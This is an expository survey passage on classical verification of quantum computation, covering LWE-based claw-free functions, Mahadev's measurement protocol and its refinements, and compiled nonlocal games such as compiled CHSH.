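A dishonest prover doesn't have to prepare this state or make these measurements. The claw-free property means that it cannot find both x₀ and x₁, but it might still find both a preimage and an equation, which together give only x₀ and one bit of information about x₁. To rule this out, the function needs a stronger property, the adaptive hardcore bit.

A device that outputs a preimage and a random d has a valid equation half the time. The adaptive hardcore bit property is that no quantum polynomial-time device can do noticeably better than 1/2. "Adaptive" means the device may choose d itself after seeing the public key. A standard hardcore bit gives the same guarantee only for a fixed d.

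The proof uses the fact that each entry of s is 0 or 1. Suppose one entry of x₀ is 6, or 110 in binary. The matching entry of x₁ is 6 if the entry of s is 0, and 5, or 101, if it is 1, so the XOR of the two is 000 or 011. If d has 010 in these positions, they contribute the entry of s to d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁). If d has 100 there, they contribute nothing. The equation adds up the contributions from all the entries, so it gives the parity of some subset of the bits of s, and a device that has x₀ and d can compute which subset.

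A device that beat 1/2 could therefore look at A and As + e and predict the parity of secret bits that it chose itself. To show that this is impossible, Brakerski and colleagues replace A with a matrix of a special form, for which As + e reveals far fewer bits than s contains. If LWE is hard, no efficient device can detect the replacement. They then prove that, for nearly every such matrix, the parity of every nonempty subset of the remaining unknown bits is almost equally likely to be 0 or 1. This covers all the subsets at once, so the device gains nothing by choosing one after it has seen the matrix, even with unlimited computing power. A device that beat 1/2 with the real matrix would therefore do worse with the replacement, and anyone could use that difference to solve LWE.

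This proof requires very large matrices. Its bound on the bias is informative only if s has more than about 60 × ℓ × log₂ q entries, where ℓ is the number of unknowns in the LWE problem that the proof assumes to be hard. With ℓ = 100 and a 30-bit modulus, that is 180,000 entries. Brakerski and colleagues estimated that a device of about 2,000 qubits could run the protocol with 50 bits of security, but they based this on standard estimates of how hard LWE is, not on the constants in their proof.

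The limit of 1/2 constrains the device much as a near-perfect CHSH score constrains the players. If a device can answer either question correctly almost every time, its two measurements must disturb each other substantially. Otherwise it could make one after the other and get both answers, which the adaptive hardcore bit property forbids. Brakerski and colleagues prove that, in the right coordinates, the device must hold a qubit close to |+⟩, which it measures in Z to give a preimage and in X to give an equation. CHSH players need a Bell pair because they cannot communicate, whereas this proof relies only on LWE being hard to solve, so a device that could solve LWE could fake every answer.

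Although the verifier has no quantum hardware, it has a secret trapdoor that the prover lacks. Anyone can check a preimage by computing f, but checking an equation requires both x₀ and x₁. The trapdoor lets the verifier compute both from y in polynomial time on an ordinary computer, while the prover cannot check its own equation. If the trapdoor leaks, the prover can also compute both inputs classically and answer either question without a quantum computer. Brakerski and colleagues used the two questions to test whether a device is quantum, and Mahadev used the same kind of state to make a prover commit to qubits before it learns how to measure them.

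### How far to trust the assumption

The main theoretical evidence that LWE is hard comes from lattices. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of some given vectors, and finding short vectors in one appears to be very difficult in high dimensions. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random LWE instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for finding fairly short vectors in every lattice. Random LWE instances are therefore hard if the hardest cases of this lattice problem are hard for quantum computers, which the proof does not establish.

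Claw-free functions also need a stronger version of the LWE assumption than most encryption does. LWE gets easier as q grows relative to the noise, and this construction needs q to be much larger than e′, which is already much larger than e. The best known algorithms take about 2^(n/log γ) steps, ignoring smaller factors, where γ measures how far from optimal the short vectors may be. This is almost exponential in n if γ is a fixed power of n, but the construction needs γ to grow faster than any power of n. If γ were 2^√n, for example, the exponent would fall to about √n. Brakerski and colleagues point out that this stronger assumption is common in homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it.

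Governments and companies also rely heavily on the hardness of related problems. *NoMod* (2025) lists the schemes that the US standards agency NIST chose in 2022 to replace encryption that quantum computers could break. Two of them, Kyber (now ML-KEM) and Dilithium, are based on Module-LWE, a version of LWE whose matrices have extra structure. PQShield (2026) found that every ML-KEM parameter set meets or exceeds its target security level against the best known attacks. This is only indirect evidence for the security of claw-free functions, which use matrices without that structure but need a larger ratio of q to noise. Banerjee and Gupta list as an open question whether the adaptive hardcore bit can be based on Ring-LWE, another structured version.

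The most serious scare came in April 2024, when Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with a ratio of q to noise that is a certain power of n. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, explained that the algorithm would not quite have broken the main lattice cryptosystems. It would probably have broken the claw-free functions, though, because an attacker can add noise to an instance to lower a larger ratio. Eight days later, Hongxun Wu and Vidick independently found a bug in the ninth step. Schneier (2024), in *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique*, quotes Chen's note that the bug has no known fix and the claim no longer holds.

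In May 2026, Ming-Xing Luo announced a quantum attack on ML-KEM, but other researchers found basic errors in it, according to the commentary site PostQuantum (2026). In August, Simon (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*, claimed to solve a problem directly relevant to claw states. The solver receives many states of the form (|0⟩|x⟩ + |1⟩|x + s⟩)/√2, each with a different random x, and must find the fixed number s. Claw states have almost the same form, because the two inputs in every claw differ by the verifier's secret.

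An efficient solution would also have led to an attack on LWE through a known reduction. Bai, Jangir and colleagues (2025) point out in *A quasi-polynomial time quantum algorithm for the extrapolated dihedral coset problem* that, with the best earlier algorithms, this route is slower than classical lattice methods. Within two weeks, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) proved in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP* that Simon's algorithm cannot find even the last bit of s noticeably better than by guessing. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2026) noted that a computer had checked their proof. Simon responded with a revised version in October, but PostQuantum (2026) reported on 11 October that Gupte and colleagues had not withdrawn their result.

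Other attacks have made slow progress. In February 2026, Bernstein (2026) drew attention to a paper that claimed to cut a few more bits from ML-KEM's security level. Each bit lost halves the attacker's work. Bernstein thought this reduction would combine with a larger one claimed in October 2025. Even the amount of work the standard attack requires is uncertain. *Refined modelling of the primal attack, and variants against Module-Learning with Errors* (2026) reports that existing estimates differ from experimental data. A verifier can make up for losses of this size by using larger matrices, but the prover then needs more qubits.

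LWE also needs to stay hard only while the protocol is running. An attack discovered later cannot help a prover that has already given its answers, whereas someone who records messages encrypted with LWE today could read them if LWE were broken in ten years.

AI systems have also begun to find attacks on lattice cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was evaluating. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview did most of the research, while people provided direction, computing resources and extensive checking, according to The Hacker News (2026). *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026) recounts that HAWK's designers then withdrew it. The attack does not weaken the claw-free functions, because HAWK is not based on LWE. But it weakens one argument for trusting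 them, that human experts have tried and failed to break LWE for twenty years. Soundness requires that the prover cannot break LWE, and a prover may be better at cryptanalysis than the people who chose to rely on that assumption.

Quantum Frontiers calls the situation win-win, because either the protocol is sound or someone has broken LWE, which would itself be a remarkable quantum feat. This is little help to a verifier who needs the right answer, because a prover that had secretly broken LWE could produce exactly the same messages as an honest one.

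## Mahadev's protocol for one prover

Post hoc verification requires hardware that measures single qubits in Z or X, and a prover that fixes its state before learning which check it faces. In April 2018, Mahadev posted a protocol that meets both requirements using only classical messages. The prover measures its own qubits, and claw-free functions stop it from fitting its state to the check. The core of the protocol is a measurement protocol that gives a classical verifier Z and X outcomes from a state the prover chooses.

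### Two keys that look alike

The verifier also needs an injective function, meaning one where every output comes from only one input. To make an injective key, the verifier takes a claw-free key and replaces the vector As + e with a random vector u. Two inputs could then collide only if u were close to A times some vector, and for large matrices a random u almost never is. The trapdoor for A still lets the verifier work out the input from the output. Under the LWE assumption, the prover can't tell the two kinds of key apart, because that would require distinguishing As + e from a random vector.

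In what follows, x₀ and x₁ leave out the first bit of the input, so a claw consists of (0, x₀) and (1, x₁).

### The four messages

The verifier first chooses a basis, Z or X, for each of the prover's n qubits.

1. The verifier generates an injective key for each qubit it wants measured in Z and a claw-free key for each one it wants measured in X. It sends all the keys and keeps the trapdoors.
2. The prover prepares its n-qubit state. It gives each qubit a preimage register that holds an equal superposition of all strings x, and computes the function with the qubit as the bit b. It then measures the outputs and sends the results y₁, …, yₙ.
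3. The verifier tosses a coin and announces either a test round or a measurement round.
4. In a test round, the prover measures every qubit and every preimage register in Z. In a measurement round, it measures them all in X. It sends the results.

After a test round, the verifier checks that each reported input gives the reported y. It rejects if any input fails this check, and otherwise records nothing.

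After a measurement round, the verifier decodes the results with its trapdoors. For a Z qubit, it ignores the prover's last message and reads the bit b from y. For an X qubit, it computes x₀ and x₁ from y. If the prover reported b′ for the qubit and d for the preimage register, the verifier records b′ ⊕ d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁).

### One qubit in both bases

Suppose the prover's qubit is in the state 0.8|0⟩ + 0.6|1⟩. An ordinary Z measurement would give 0 with probability 64%. An ordinary X measurement would give + with probability (0.8 + 0.6)²/2, or 98%.

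If the verifier wants a Z outcome, it sends an injective key. Each output then comes from only one value of b, so when the prover measures the output, it also measures its qubit in Z. With probability 64%, y comes from an input that starts with 0, and the verifier finds that 0 by inverting y. The prover therefore reveals the Z outcome in its first message, before it knows what kind of round it is in.

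If the verifier wants an X outcome, it sends a claw-free key. Suppose the prover's y comes from the claw (0, 01) and (1, 11). Because y is equally compatible with both values of b, the amplitudes survive, and the prover holds

0.8|0⟩|01⟩ + 0.6|1⟩|11⟩.

The qubit is now entangled with its preimage register. Measuring the register in X gives a string d and multiplies the amplitude of |b⟩ by −1 if d·x_b = 1. Here x₀ ⊕ x₁ = 10, so there are four equally likely cases:

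| d | Qubit afterwards, up to an overall sign | Chance that the prover reports 0 | d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁) | Chance that the verifier records 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0.8\|0⟩ + 0.6\|1⟩ | 98% | 0 | 98% |
| 01 | 0.8\|0⟩ + 0.6\|1⟩ | 98% | 0 | 98% |
| 10 | 0.8\|0⟩ − 0.6\|1⟩ | 2% | 1 | 98% |
| 11 | 0.8\|0⟩ − 0.6\|1⟩ | 2% | 1 | 98% |

The prover sees a 0 half the time and each d a quarter of the time. It would see the same frequencies with an injective key, because it would be measuring a fixed string in the X basis. Only someone who knows x₀ ⊕ x₁ can tell when to flip the outcome to recover the 98%.

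In the real protocol, the verifier rejects d if it is all zeros or one of a few other strings that would make the correction predictable. Preimages are at least hundreds of bits long, so an honest prover almost never gets one of these strings.

### Why the outcomes must come from a real state

The gate check for the do-nothing circuit from post hoc verification requires an X measurement of the clock qubit to give +. A prover that falsely claims an output of 1 could pass every check if it knew in advance which one was coming, but the keys do not reveal this.

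The prover might try using no quantum state. For each qubit it picks the bit 0 and some string x₀, and computes y from them. It passes every test round, because it knows a valid input for each y. It also passes the Z check, because the verifier reads a 0 from both outputs. In the gate check, the verifier records b′ ⊕ d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁) for the clock qubit. The prover knows x₀ and can choose b′ and d freely, but to force the result to be 0 it would have to predict d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁), which the adaptive hardcore bit property rules out. The verifier therefore records 0 or 1 with equal probability, as it would for an X measurement of |0⟩. The prover thus reproduces the statistics of an honest prover holding |0⟩|0⟩, and it fails a quarter of the checks.

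Mahadev proves that something similar happens with every efficient prover. She first considers a prover that always passes the test round. After this prover sends y for a qubit with a claw-free key, its state must be a combination of |0⟩|x₀⟩ and |1⟩|x₁⟩, each possibly entangled with the rest of its memory. With an injective key, only one of these terms is present, and the verifier reads its bit from y.

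In a measurement round, the prover can still apply any operation before it measures in X. Some operations, such as a sign flip on |1⟩, leave the qubit's Z value unchanged. The protocol does not prevent these, but they are harmless because the prover could have applied them before computing y and then followed the protocol honestly on the resulting state. Operations that change the bit are more dangerous, because y already fixes the Z outcome, and the X outcomes might then come from a different state than the Z outcome.

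Any operation on the qubit is a sum of a part that keeps the bit and a part that flips it. The flip alone has no effect on an X measurement, so the danger lies in interference between the two parts. A random sign flip, applied both before and after the operation, would cancel that interference. Nobody applies these sign flips, but the cryptography has the same effect:

- A sign flip after the operation would reverse the verifier's correction, d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁). The correction already looks random to the prover, so the reversal makes no difference that an efficient device could notice.
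- A sign flip before the operation would turn |0⟩|x₀⟩ + |1⟩|x₁⟩ into |0⟩|x₀⟩ − |1⟩|x₁⟩. A device that could tell these states apart could also work out d·(x₀ ⊕ x₁) for a fixed string d, which is hard too.

With the interference gone, the prover is in effect honest about some state ρ. This is the state that would result if the verifier sent claw-free keys for all the qubits and applied its corrections to them, so the X outcomes match those of ρ by construction. The real protocol uses injective keys for the Z qubits, but no efficient device can detect the switch, because a Z outcome needs no correction and therefore no trapdoor.

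Therefore, for every choice of bases, the verifier's results are computationally indistinguishable from those of measuring a single n-qubit state that does not depend on the choice. The two distributions need not be identical. Computational indistinguishability is enough for verification because the verifier's energy test is an efficient computation. If a false claim passed the test noticeably more often than any real state could, the test would distinguish the two distributions.

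If the prover fails test rounds with probability p, its results differ by at most about √p from those of a prover that always passes. A failure rate of 1% therefore allows a deviation of about 0.1, and reducing the deviation to 0.01 requires a failure rate of 0.01%.

*Succinct Classical Verification of Quantum Computation* (Bartusek, Kalai and colleagues, 2022) gives a simpler proof that resembles the analysis of the CHSH game. It treats the prover's two possible answers for each qubit as two measurements of the prover's internal state. The adaptive hardcore bit makes the two measurements for the same qubit anticommute, as Z and X do. Because the keys are indistinguishable, measuring one qubit in Z does not noticeably disturb the X outcome of another. A circuit like the ones in self-testing then moves the hidden state into n fresh qubits. Mahadev's proof needs two hardcore bit properties,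 one for each sign flip, while this proof needs only the adaptive one.

### Attaching the energy test

To verify a computation in BQP, the verifier runs post hoc verification but uses the measurement protocol in place of its own measuring device. It randomly picks a check for each of many copies of the lowest-energy state and chooses keys that match each check. In a measurement round, it decodes the outcomes and accepts if few enough checks fail. For the circuit with a single NOT gate, the verifier chooses two injective keys for each copy that gets the Z check and two claw-free keys for each copy that gets the gate check.

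With enough copies, any state for a false claim has only a negligible probability of passing the energy test, meaning a probability that shrinks faster than the inverse of any polynomial. Chia, Chung and Yamakawa (2019) explain in *Classical Verification of Quantum Computations with Efficient Verifier* that a prover certain to pass the test round therefore almost always fails the measurement round. Such a prover still gets a false claim accepted half the time, because half the rounds are test rounds.

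A prover that sometimes fails the test round is harder to analyse. Its state splits into a part that passes the test and a part that fails it, and each part alone convinces the verifier of a false claim at most about half the time. But the two parts can interfere, and Mahadev allowed for this by bounding the chance of accepting a false claim at 3/4. *Non-interactive classical verification of quantum computation* (Alagic, Childs and colleagues, 2019) lowered the bound to 1/2, which is the best possible for a single run. If the verifier repeats the protocol and rejects after any failure, it needs 17 runs with the first bound, or 7 with the second, to get that chance below 1%.

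### Fewer messages

Running the protocol many times in a row takes many rounds of messages, so it would be better to run all the copies at once. This does not automatically work for arguments, and it fails for some classical ones. The prover sees the challenges for all the copies before it answers any of them, so its answer in one copy can depend on the challenges in the others.

Alagic and colleagues and Chia and colleagues independently proved that parallel repetition does work here. With k copies there are 2ᵏ possible strings of challenges, one bit per copy. Alagic and colleagues show that, for an efficient prover and a false claim, the states that would satisfy the verifier on different strings are nearly orthogonal. A state that would satisfy the verifier on one string is therefore unlikely to satisfy it on another, and the prover succeeds with probability at most about 2⁻ᵏ. Chia and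 colleagues instead sort the prover's possible states by how likely they are to pass the test in each copy. Both proofs assume only that LWE is hard.

Alagic and colleagues also move the keys to a setup phase, before anyone has chosen a computation, so the verifier picks its bases at random. A check on two qubits needs one particular pair of bases, which the random choice matches a quarter of the time, so the prover prepares about four times as many copies to compensate. The verifier can publish one set of keys and then receive proofs of different claims from many provers.

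The verifier's only remaining message is the challenge, which is just a string of coin tosses. In the Fiat–Shamir transformation, a standard technique in cryptography, the prover computes the challenge itself by applying a public hash function to the claim, the keys and its values of y. After the setup, the protocol is then a single message from the prover. However, a cheating prover can try new values of y until the hash gives a challenge it can answer. With 7 copies, that would take about 128 tries, so the protocol needs enough copies to make the search infeasible.

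Both groups prove soundness in the quantum random oracle model, which treats the hash function as a random function that everyone can evaluate, including on superpositions. A real hash function is a fixed program, so the proof is strong evidence that the protocol is sound but does not reduce its soundness to LWE. Alagic and colleagues leave open whether any concrete hash function would suffice.

The verifier in these versions still has to make a key for every qubit and read every answer. Bartusek and colleagues replace the list of keys with a short program that produces any key on request, and the prover's long answers with short proofs about them. Apart from the time to read the input, the verifier's time then grows only as a power of the logarithm of the computation's length. They hide the secrets inside the program with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that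 nobody can tell apart two that compute the same function. They have to assume that this obfuscation withstands quantum attacks, which is a much stronger assumption than LWE. They need only LWE to check a batch of claims with about as much work as one claim requires.

### Hiding the witness from the verifier

The protocol also works for problems in QMA, where the prover holds a quantum witness that it may want to keep secret. The prover's measurement results could reveal something about the witness. A protocol is zero-knowledge if the verifier learns nothing except that the claim is true, meaning that someone without the witness could efficiently simulate everything the verifier sees.

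*Classical zero-knowledge arguments for quantum computations* gave the first classical zero-knowledge version of Mahadev's protocol by combining it with an existing zero-knowledge protocol that needed quantum communication. Alagic and colleagues achieved zero knowledge with a single message after setup. Their prover sends a classical zero-knowledge proof that it has measurement results the verifier would accept, rather than the results themselves.

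Whether the verifier would accept depends on its trapdoors, which the prover must not learn, so the setup gives the prover a copy of them under fully homomorphic encryption. The prover constructs its proof by computing on the encrypted trapdoors and returns the encrypted result for the verifier to decrypt. The encryption must also hide which computation the prover carried out. A trusted party has to run the setup, because a dishonest verifier could supply malformed keys to extract information about the witness. Bartusek and colleagues describe another method, based on classical two-party computation, that needs no computational assumptions beyond those of the protocol it starts from.

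### Keeping the only copy of a witness

Every version so far consumes many copies of the witness, which the prover may be unable to supply for a QMA problem. For example, quantum money is a state that only the issuing bank can duplicate. An owner using these protocols to prove that they hold a valid banknote would need many copies of it, which they cannot make, and the protocol would destroy them all.

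*How to Classically Verify a Quantum Cat without Killing it* (Kalai, Khurana and Raizes, 2026) gives a protocol that needs only one copy of the witness. If a quantum verifier would accept the witness almost certainly, the classical verifier does too, and the prover gets the witness back almost unchanged. The guarantee is weaker for other witnesses. If the quantum verifier accepts good witnesses with probability at least a and false claims with probability at most b, the classical verifier accepts a good witness with probability at least about (a − b)/(2 − a − b). This bound is 1/3 for the usual thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3, and 98% for thresholds of 99% and 1%. The chance of accepting a false claim is always negligible.

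The prover in this protocol computes its answers in superposition, without measuring them, and then proves that the verifier would accept them. The proof uses a new kind of argument that leaves the superposition intact. The functions have a mode in which the verifier's trapdoor can restore a state after the prover has sent y. The only measurement that affects the witness is then the verifier's decision to accept or reject. If acceptance is almost certain, this measurement hardly changes the witness.

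With the Hamiltonians used earlier, even an honest prover is not almost certain to be accepted, because splitting the checks into X and Z products makes it fail some of them. Kalai and colleagues use a recent construction that avoids this. Each run may still accept a false claim with probability close to one, but the prover can reuse the witness, so the verifier repeats the test until the error is negligible. The repetitions must run one after another, and whether a constant number of messages could be enough is an open problem. The witness is guaranteed to survive only if the verifier is honest. A malicious verifier might be able to destroy it by departing from the protocol.

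The soundness proof shows how to extract a witness from any prover that convinces the verifier. The extractor uses different keys, which disable the recovery of the state, and the prover cannot tell which keys it has received. This avoids giving the extractor and the prover a copy each, which quantum mechanics forbids in general.

### A barrier to proving non-interactive protocols sound

The single-message version relies on an idealised hash function, and a protocol that is sound under LWE or a similar assumption would be preferable. Barhoush, Morimae and colleagues (2026) show in *Separating Non-Interactive Classical Verification of Quantum Computation from Falsifiable Assumptions* that the usual kind of proof, a black-box reduction to a falsifiable assumption, cannot establish such soundness for QMA. An assumption is falsifiable if an efficient referee can play a game against an attacker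 and tell whether the attacker has broken it. LWE and nearly all other standard assumptions in cryptography are falsifiable. A black-box reduction is an efficient algorithm that breaks the assumption by consulting any successful cheating prover, without looking at how that prover works.

Suppose there were such a reduction. Barhoush and colleagues construct an inefficient cheating prover whose proofs of false claims no efficient quantum device can distinguish from honest proofs of true ones. The reduction must break the assumption with this prover's help. It must also succeed when the prover is replaced by an efficient algorithm that samples true claims along with their witnesses and proves them honestly, because the reduction cannot distinguish the two. The reduction and this algorithm together would then break the assumption efficiently, so the assumption must be false.

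The result itself assumes that some QMA problems stay hard even for a quantum computer that can call on a solver for every problem with a classical witness. Barhoush and colleagues support this assumption by constructing such a problem relative to a quantum oracle. The barrier applies only to protocols whose setup does not depend on the claim, and only when the prover may choose its claim after seeing the keys. It does not cover BQP, because a quantum computer can decide whether a BQP claim is false. The soundness of a BQP protocol is therefore itself a falsifiable assumption, and this kind of argument cannot separate soundness from falsifiable assumptions. Barhoush and colleagues expect a related argument to rule out purely classical reductions for BQP, but they have not worked it out.

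### Controlling more than a yes or no answer

Many uses of a quantum computer call for a random sample from a circuit's output, or a quantum state for a later step, rather than a yes or no. Mahadev's protocol measures the prover's whole state and so leaves nothing to use. The verifier could ask for N states, test all but one chosen at random, and use that one. But a single bad state then goes untested with probability 1/N, so reducing the error to one in a million takes a million states. For yes/no problems, a majority vote over several runs reduces the error much faster, but this doesn't work for random samples.

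*The Entire Quantum Computer on a Classical Leash* (Kalai, Khurana and Raizes, 2026) removes this limit, assuming only that LWE is hard. The prover commits to a history state, and the verifier tests this state without destroying it. The verifier then asks for the clock register. If the clock reads T, the rest of the state is the output of the circuit. Otherwise, the prover and verifier try again. The existing method for preserving witnesses reveals the verifier's decoding key during the test. Once the prover has the key, its commitment no longer binds it, so it could swap the tested state for another. The new protocol keeps the key secret during the test, so the prover stays bound afterwards.

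The verifier can now obtain a sample whose distribution no efficient device can distinguish from the right one, as long as the prover does not abort. It can also have the prover prepare a state without revealing how to make further copies. Earlier protocols of this kind handled only restricted families of states and had larger errors. One of them, in *Quantum cryptography with classical communication* (2022), was directly inspired by Mahadev's. The verifier can also store private quantum data on the prover's machine and use it in later computations, checking between steps that the prover has not tampered with it.

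The circuits may contain only gates with real entries, because no classical exchange can distinguish a state from its complex conjugate. Any quantum circuit can be rewritten in this form. The general security guarantee is also slightly weaker than the standard one, because it makes the error smaller than the inverse of any polynomial chosen in advance, but not negligible. For sampling and several other applications, the error is negligible. Kalai and colleagues identify a missing component that would close this gap. They report that ChatGPT 6 has produced a proposed construction of it, which they are still checking.

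## Turning two-prover games into one-prover protocols

In a two-prover protocol, neither prover knows the other's question, and distance is only one way to ensure this. *Quantum Advantage from Any Non-Local Game* (Kalai, Lombardi and colleagues, 2022) gave a general method, called a compiler, for turning any game for separated players into a protocol for one device. The device plays both roles in turn, and encryption stops it from reading the first player's question. Researchers can then reuse two-prover games and much of the mathematics behind them.

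### Computing on encrypted data

The compiler uses quantum homomorphic encryption, which lets a quantum computer run a circuit on data it cannot read. The verifier encrypts a message with a secret key and sends it to the prover. The prover runs a circuit on it and gets an encrypted result, which only the verifier can decrypt. The encryption is secure if no efficient quantum device can tell apart the encryptions of two different messages.

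The best-known schemes, by Mahadev and by Zvika Brakerski, hide a qubit as Broadbent's verifier does, with random bit and sign flips. Two key bits record the flips, and the prover holds these bits in encrypted form. To apply a Hadamard gate to the original qubit, the prover applies it to the encrypted one and swaps the two encrypted key bits, because the gate turns bit flips into sign flips and vice versa.

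The Toffoli gate, which flips a third qubit if the first two are both 1, is harder. It can leave behind an unwanted CNOT gate, and whether the prover must undo it depends on a key bit the prover cannot read. The prover does this with a superposition of inputs to a claw-free function, so the security of these schemes also relies on LWE.

The compiler also needs the encryption to preserve entanglement. If the prover runs an encrypted circuit on one half of a Bell pair, the decrypted result must be correlated with the other half just as it would be without encryption. Kalai and colleagues show that both schemes have this property.

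### Compiled CHSH, message by message

Suppose the verifier draws the questions x = 1 and y = 1 for a CHSH game.

1. The verifier encrypts x under a fresh key and sends it.
2. The prover prepares a Bell pair. Under the encryption, it measures the first qubit as Alice would, in Z if x is 0 and in X if x is 1. It sends back the encrypted answer a. Suppose a is 0, which leaves the second qubit in the state |+⟩.
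3. The verifier sends y without encrypting it.
4. The prover measures the second qubit at −22.5°, as Bob would, and sends the outcome b. Since |+⟩ lies at 45°, b is 1 with probability sin²(67.5°), or 85.4%.

The verifier decrypts a and checks that the two answers differ, which is the winning condition when both questions are 1. The other question pairs give the same probability of winning, so an honest prover wins as often as two entangled players.

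The prover fixes a before it sees y, so its first answer cannot depend on the second question. When it chooses b, it still holds the encryption of x and can compute with it, for example to produce an encryption of x AND y. But it has to send b unencrypted, and it cannot decrypt the result.

The order of the messages matters as much as the encryption. An older idea was to encrypt both questions under separate keys and send them together. Natarajan and Zhang (2023), in *Bounding the Quantum Value of Compiled Nonlocal Games*, recount that this fails for some encryption schemes, because the prover can choose its two answers jointly and produce correlations that are impossible even for entangled players. In the CHSH game, for example, it could answer question x with a random bit a and question y with b = a ⊕ (x AND y). Each answer alone is uniformly random and reveals nothing about the other player's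 question, but together they win every time.

### Why a classical prover gains nothing

The limit of 3/4 also holds for classical provers in the compiled game. Suppose a classical program wins with probability p. After it sends its encrypted answer, one can save a copy of its memory, send it y = 0 and record its answer b₀. One can then restore the copy, send it y = 1 and record b₁. If both answers would have won, then a ⊕ b₀ = 0 and a ⊕ b₁ = x, so b₀ ⊕ b₁ = x. This happens with probability at least 2p − 1. If a program won 80% of the time, this procedure would recover x at least 60% of the time, which would break the encryption.

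Kalai and colleagues prove that the classical limit carries over to the one-prover protocol for every game. Their general proof turns any successful cheating strategy into an attack on the encryption, and the attack takes time exponential in the length of the first question and answer. Large games may therefore need encryption that withstands much longer attacks, although the proof avoids this requirement for some large games, including many repetitions of a small two-player game.

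Nobody can rewind a quantum prover like this, because the measurement that gives b₀ disturbs the qubit that would have given b₁. An honest quantum prover can therefore win 85.4% of the time without revealing x. For the same reason, the classical proof does not limit dishonest quantum provers. Kalai and colleagues left open how well these provers could do, and did not rule out even a perfect score in compiled CHSH.

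### Why a quantum prover cannot beat 85.4%

Natarajan and Zhang proved that no efficient quantum prover can win compiled CHSH more than 85.4% of the time, up to a negligible amount. In one of their two proofs, they use the measurements of a prover that exceeds the limit to guess x better than chance. The other adapts the sum-of-squares proof of Tsirelson's bound. With answers counted as +1 and −1, the identity for two players can also be written with Alice and Bob exchanged:

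2√2 − C = (1/√2) · [(A₀ − (B₀ + B₁)/√2)² + (A₁ − (B₀ − B₁)/√2)²].

A single prover makes only one of Alice's measurements in each run, so the first square describes runs with x = 0 and the second describes runs with x = 1. Expanding the first square gives a term ½(B₀B₁ + B₁B₀), and the second gives the same term with a minus sign. For two separated players, these terms cancel because Bob's qubits are in the same state whichever question Alice was asked.

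In the compiled game, the prover's state after an encryption of 0 may differ from its state after an encryption of 1. But an efficient device can estimate the average of B₀B₁ + B₁B₀, so if that average differed noticeably between the two states, the device could break the encryption by telling them apart. The terms must therefore cancel up to a negligible amount. Since the squares cannot be negative on average, the score S is at most 2√2 plus a negligible amount.

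Rigidity also carries over. If the prover's score is near perfect, both squares are close to zero, so its two second-round measurements approximately anticommute. The prover must therefore hold a qubit that it measures in Z for one question and in X for the other.

Natarajan and Zhang used this result to verify any computation in BQP by compiling a two-prover verification protocol. Their soundness proof closely follows the proof for the original two-prover protocol. The compiled protocol achieves the same thing as Mahadev's, and they describe its analysis as much simpler.

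### Bounds for other games

A similar proof for another game needs a suitable sum of squares, which some games probably lack. *A bound on the quantum value of all compiled nonlocal games* (2024) took a different approach and gave the first upper bound on compiled scores that applies to every two-player game. As the security parameter λ (a number that sets the strength of the encryption) goes to infinity, the best compiled score cannot stay above the game's commuting-operator value, which is the best score for players whose measurements commute but who need not hold separate systems. For some games, this value is higher than players with separate systems can reach.

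That result did not give the rate at which the extra advantage disappears. *A convergent sum-of-squares hierarchy for compiled nonlocal games* (2025) points out that a protocol designer needs this rate to choose a concrete λ. Earlier proofs for particular games, including CHSH, did give a rate.

Several 2025 papers addressed this problem. *Bounding the asymptotic quantum value of all multipartite compiled non-local games* extended the limit to any number of players, still without a rate. *Quantitative Quantum Soundness for Bipartite Compiled Bell Games* gave bounds at finite λ for two players. *Quantitative quantum soundness for all multipartite compiled nonlocal games* gave them for any number of players, showing that the compiled score stays within a negligible distance of a benchmark taken from the original game.

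"Negligible" still describes what happens to a fixed game as λ grows. It does not by itself give a key length for a particular computation, and a verification game grows with the circuit. Natarajan and Zhang, and later Holler and Natarajan, therefore proved soundness directly for the games they used.

It is also unclear how closely a successful single prover must resemble two entangled players. Holler and Natarajan ask whether a prover could pass a compiled test for n Bell pairs with far less entanglement than n pairs contain. If so, the best compiled strategies could be far from any two-player strategy, which would limit proofs that try to convert one into the other.

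*A Modular Approach to Succinct Arguments for QMA* (2026) generalised the compiler so that the prover can compute the first player's answer through any blind delegation protocol with classical messages, not only homomorphic encryption.

### Preparing states that only the verifier knows

After the second message of compiled CHSH, the prover's remaining qubit is in one of the states |0⟩, |1⟩, |+⟩ and |−⟩. The verifier knows which, because it knows x and can decrypt a, but the prover does not. The effect is the same as if the verifier had prepared the qubit and sent it. This is called remote state preparation, and it lets a classical verifier run protocols that would otherwise require it to send qubits.

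Broadbent's protocol needs ten states: |0⟩, |1⟩ and the eight states |+_θ⟩ whose angles are multiples of 45°. A 2019 protocol by Alexandru Gheorghiu and Vidick covers all ten, but its complexity grows as 1/ε³ for an error of ε per qubit. A circuit of g gates needs about g qubits with errors of order 1/g each, so the total complexity grows as g⁴. Holler and Natarajan point out that this is worse than Mahadev's protocol, whose complexity they put at g³. They also report that the 2019 proof mistakenly omits the possibility that the prover uses the complex conjugates of the intended states. A more efficient protocol by Jiayu Zhang prepares only the eight states |+_θ⟩.

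Holler and Natarajan's protocol, from September 2026, prepares all ten kinds of state with an overall error that does not grow with the number of qubits.

1. For each qubit, the verifier chooses one of five measurements: X, Y, Z, F = (Y − X)/√2 or G = (X + Y)/√2. It sends the list in encrypted form.
2. The prover prepares Bell pairs, measures one half of each under the encryption, and returns the encrypted outcomes.
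3. The verifier decrypts the outcomes and works out the states of the remaining qubits. For example, the list Z, G, X with outcomes 1, 0, 1 leaves |1⟩, |+_45°⟩ and |−⟩.
4. The verifier runs the rest of Broadbent's protocol, which needs only classical messages.

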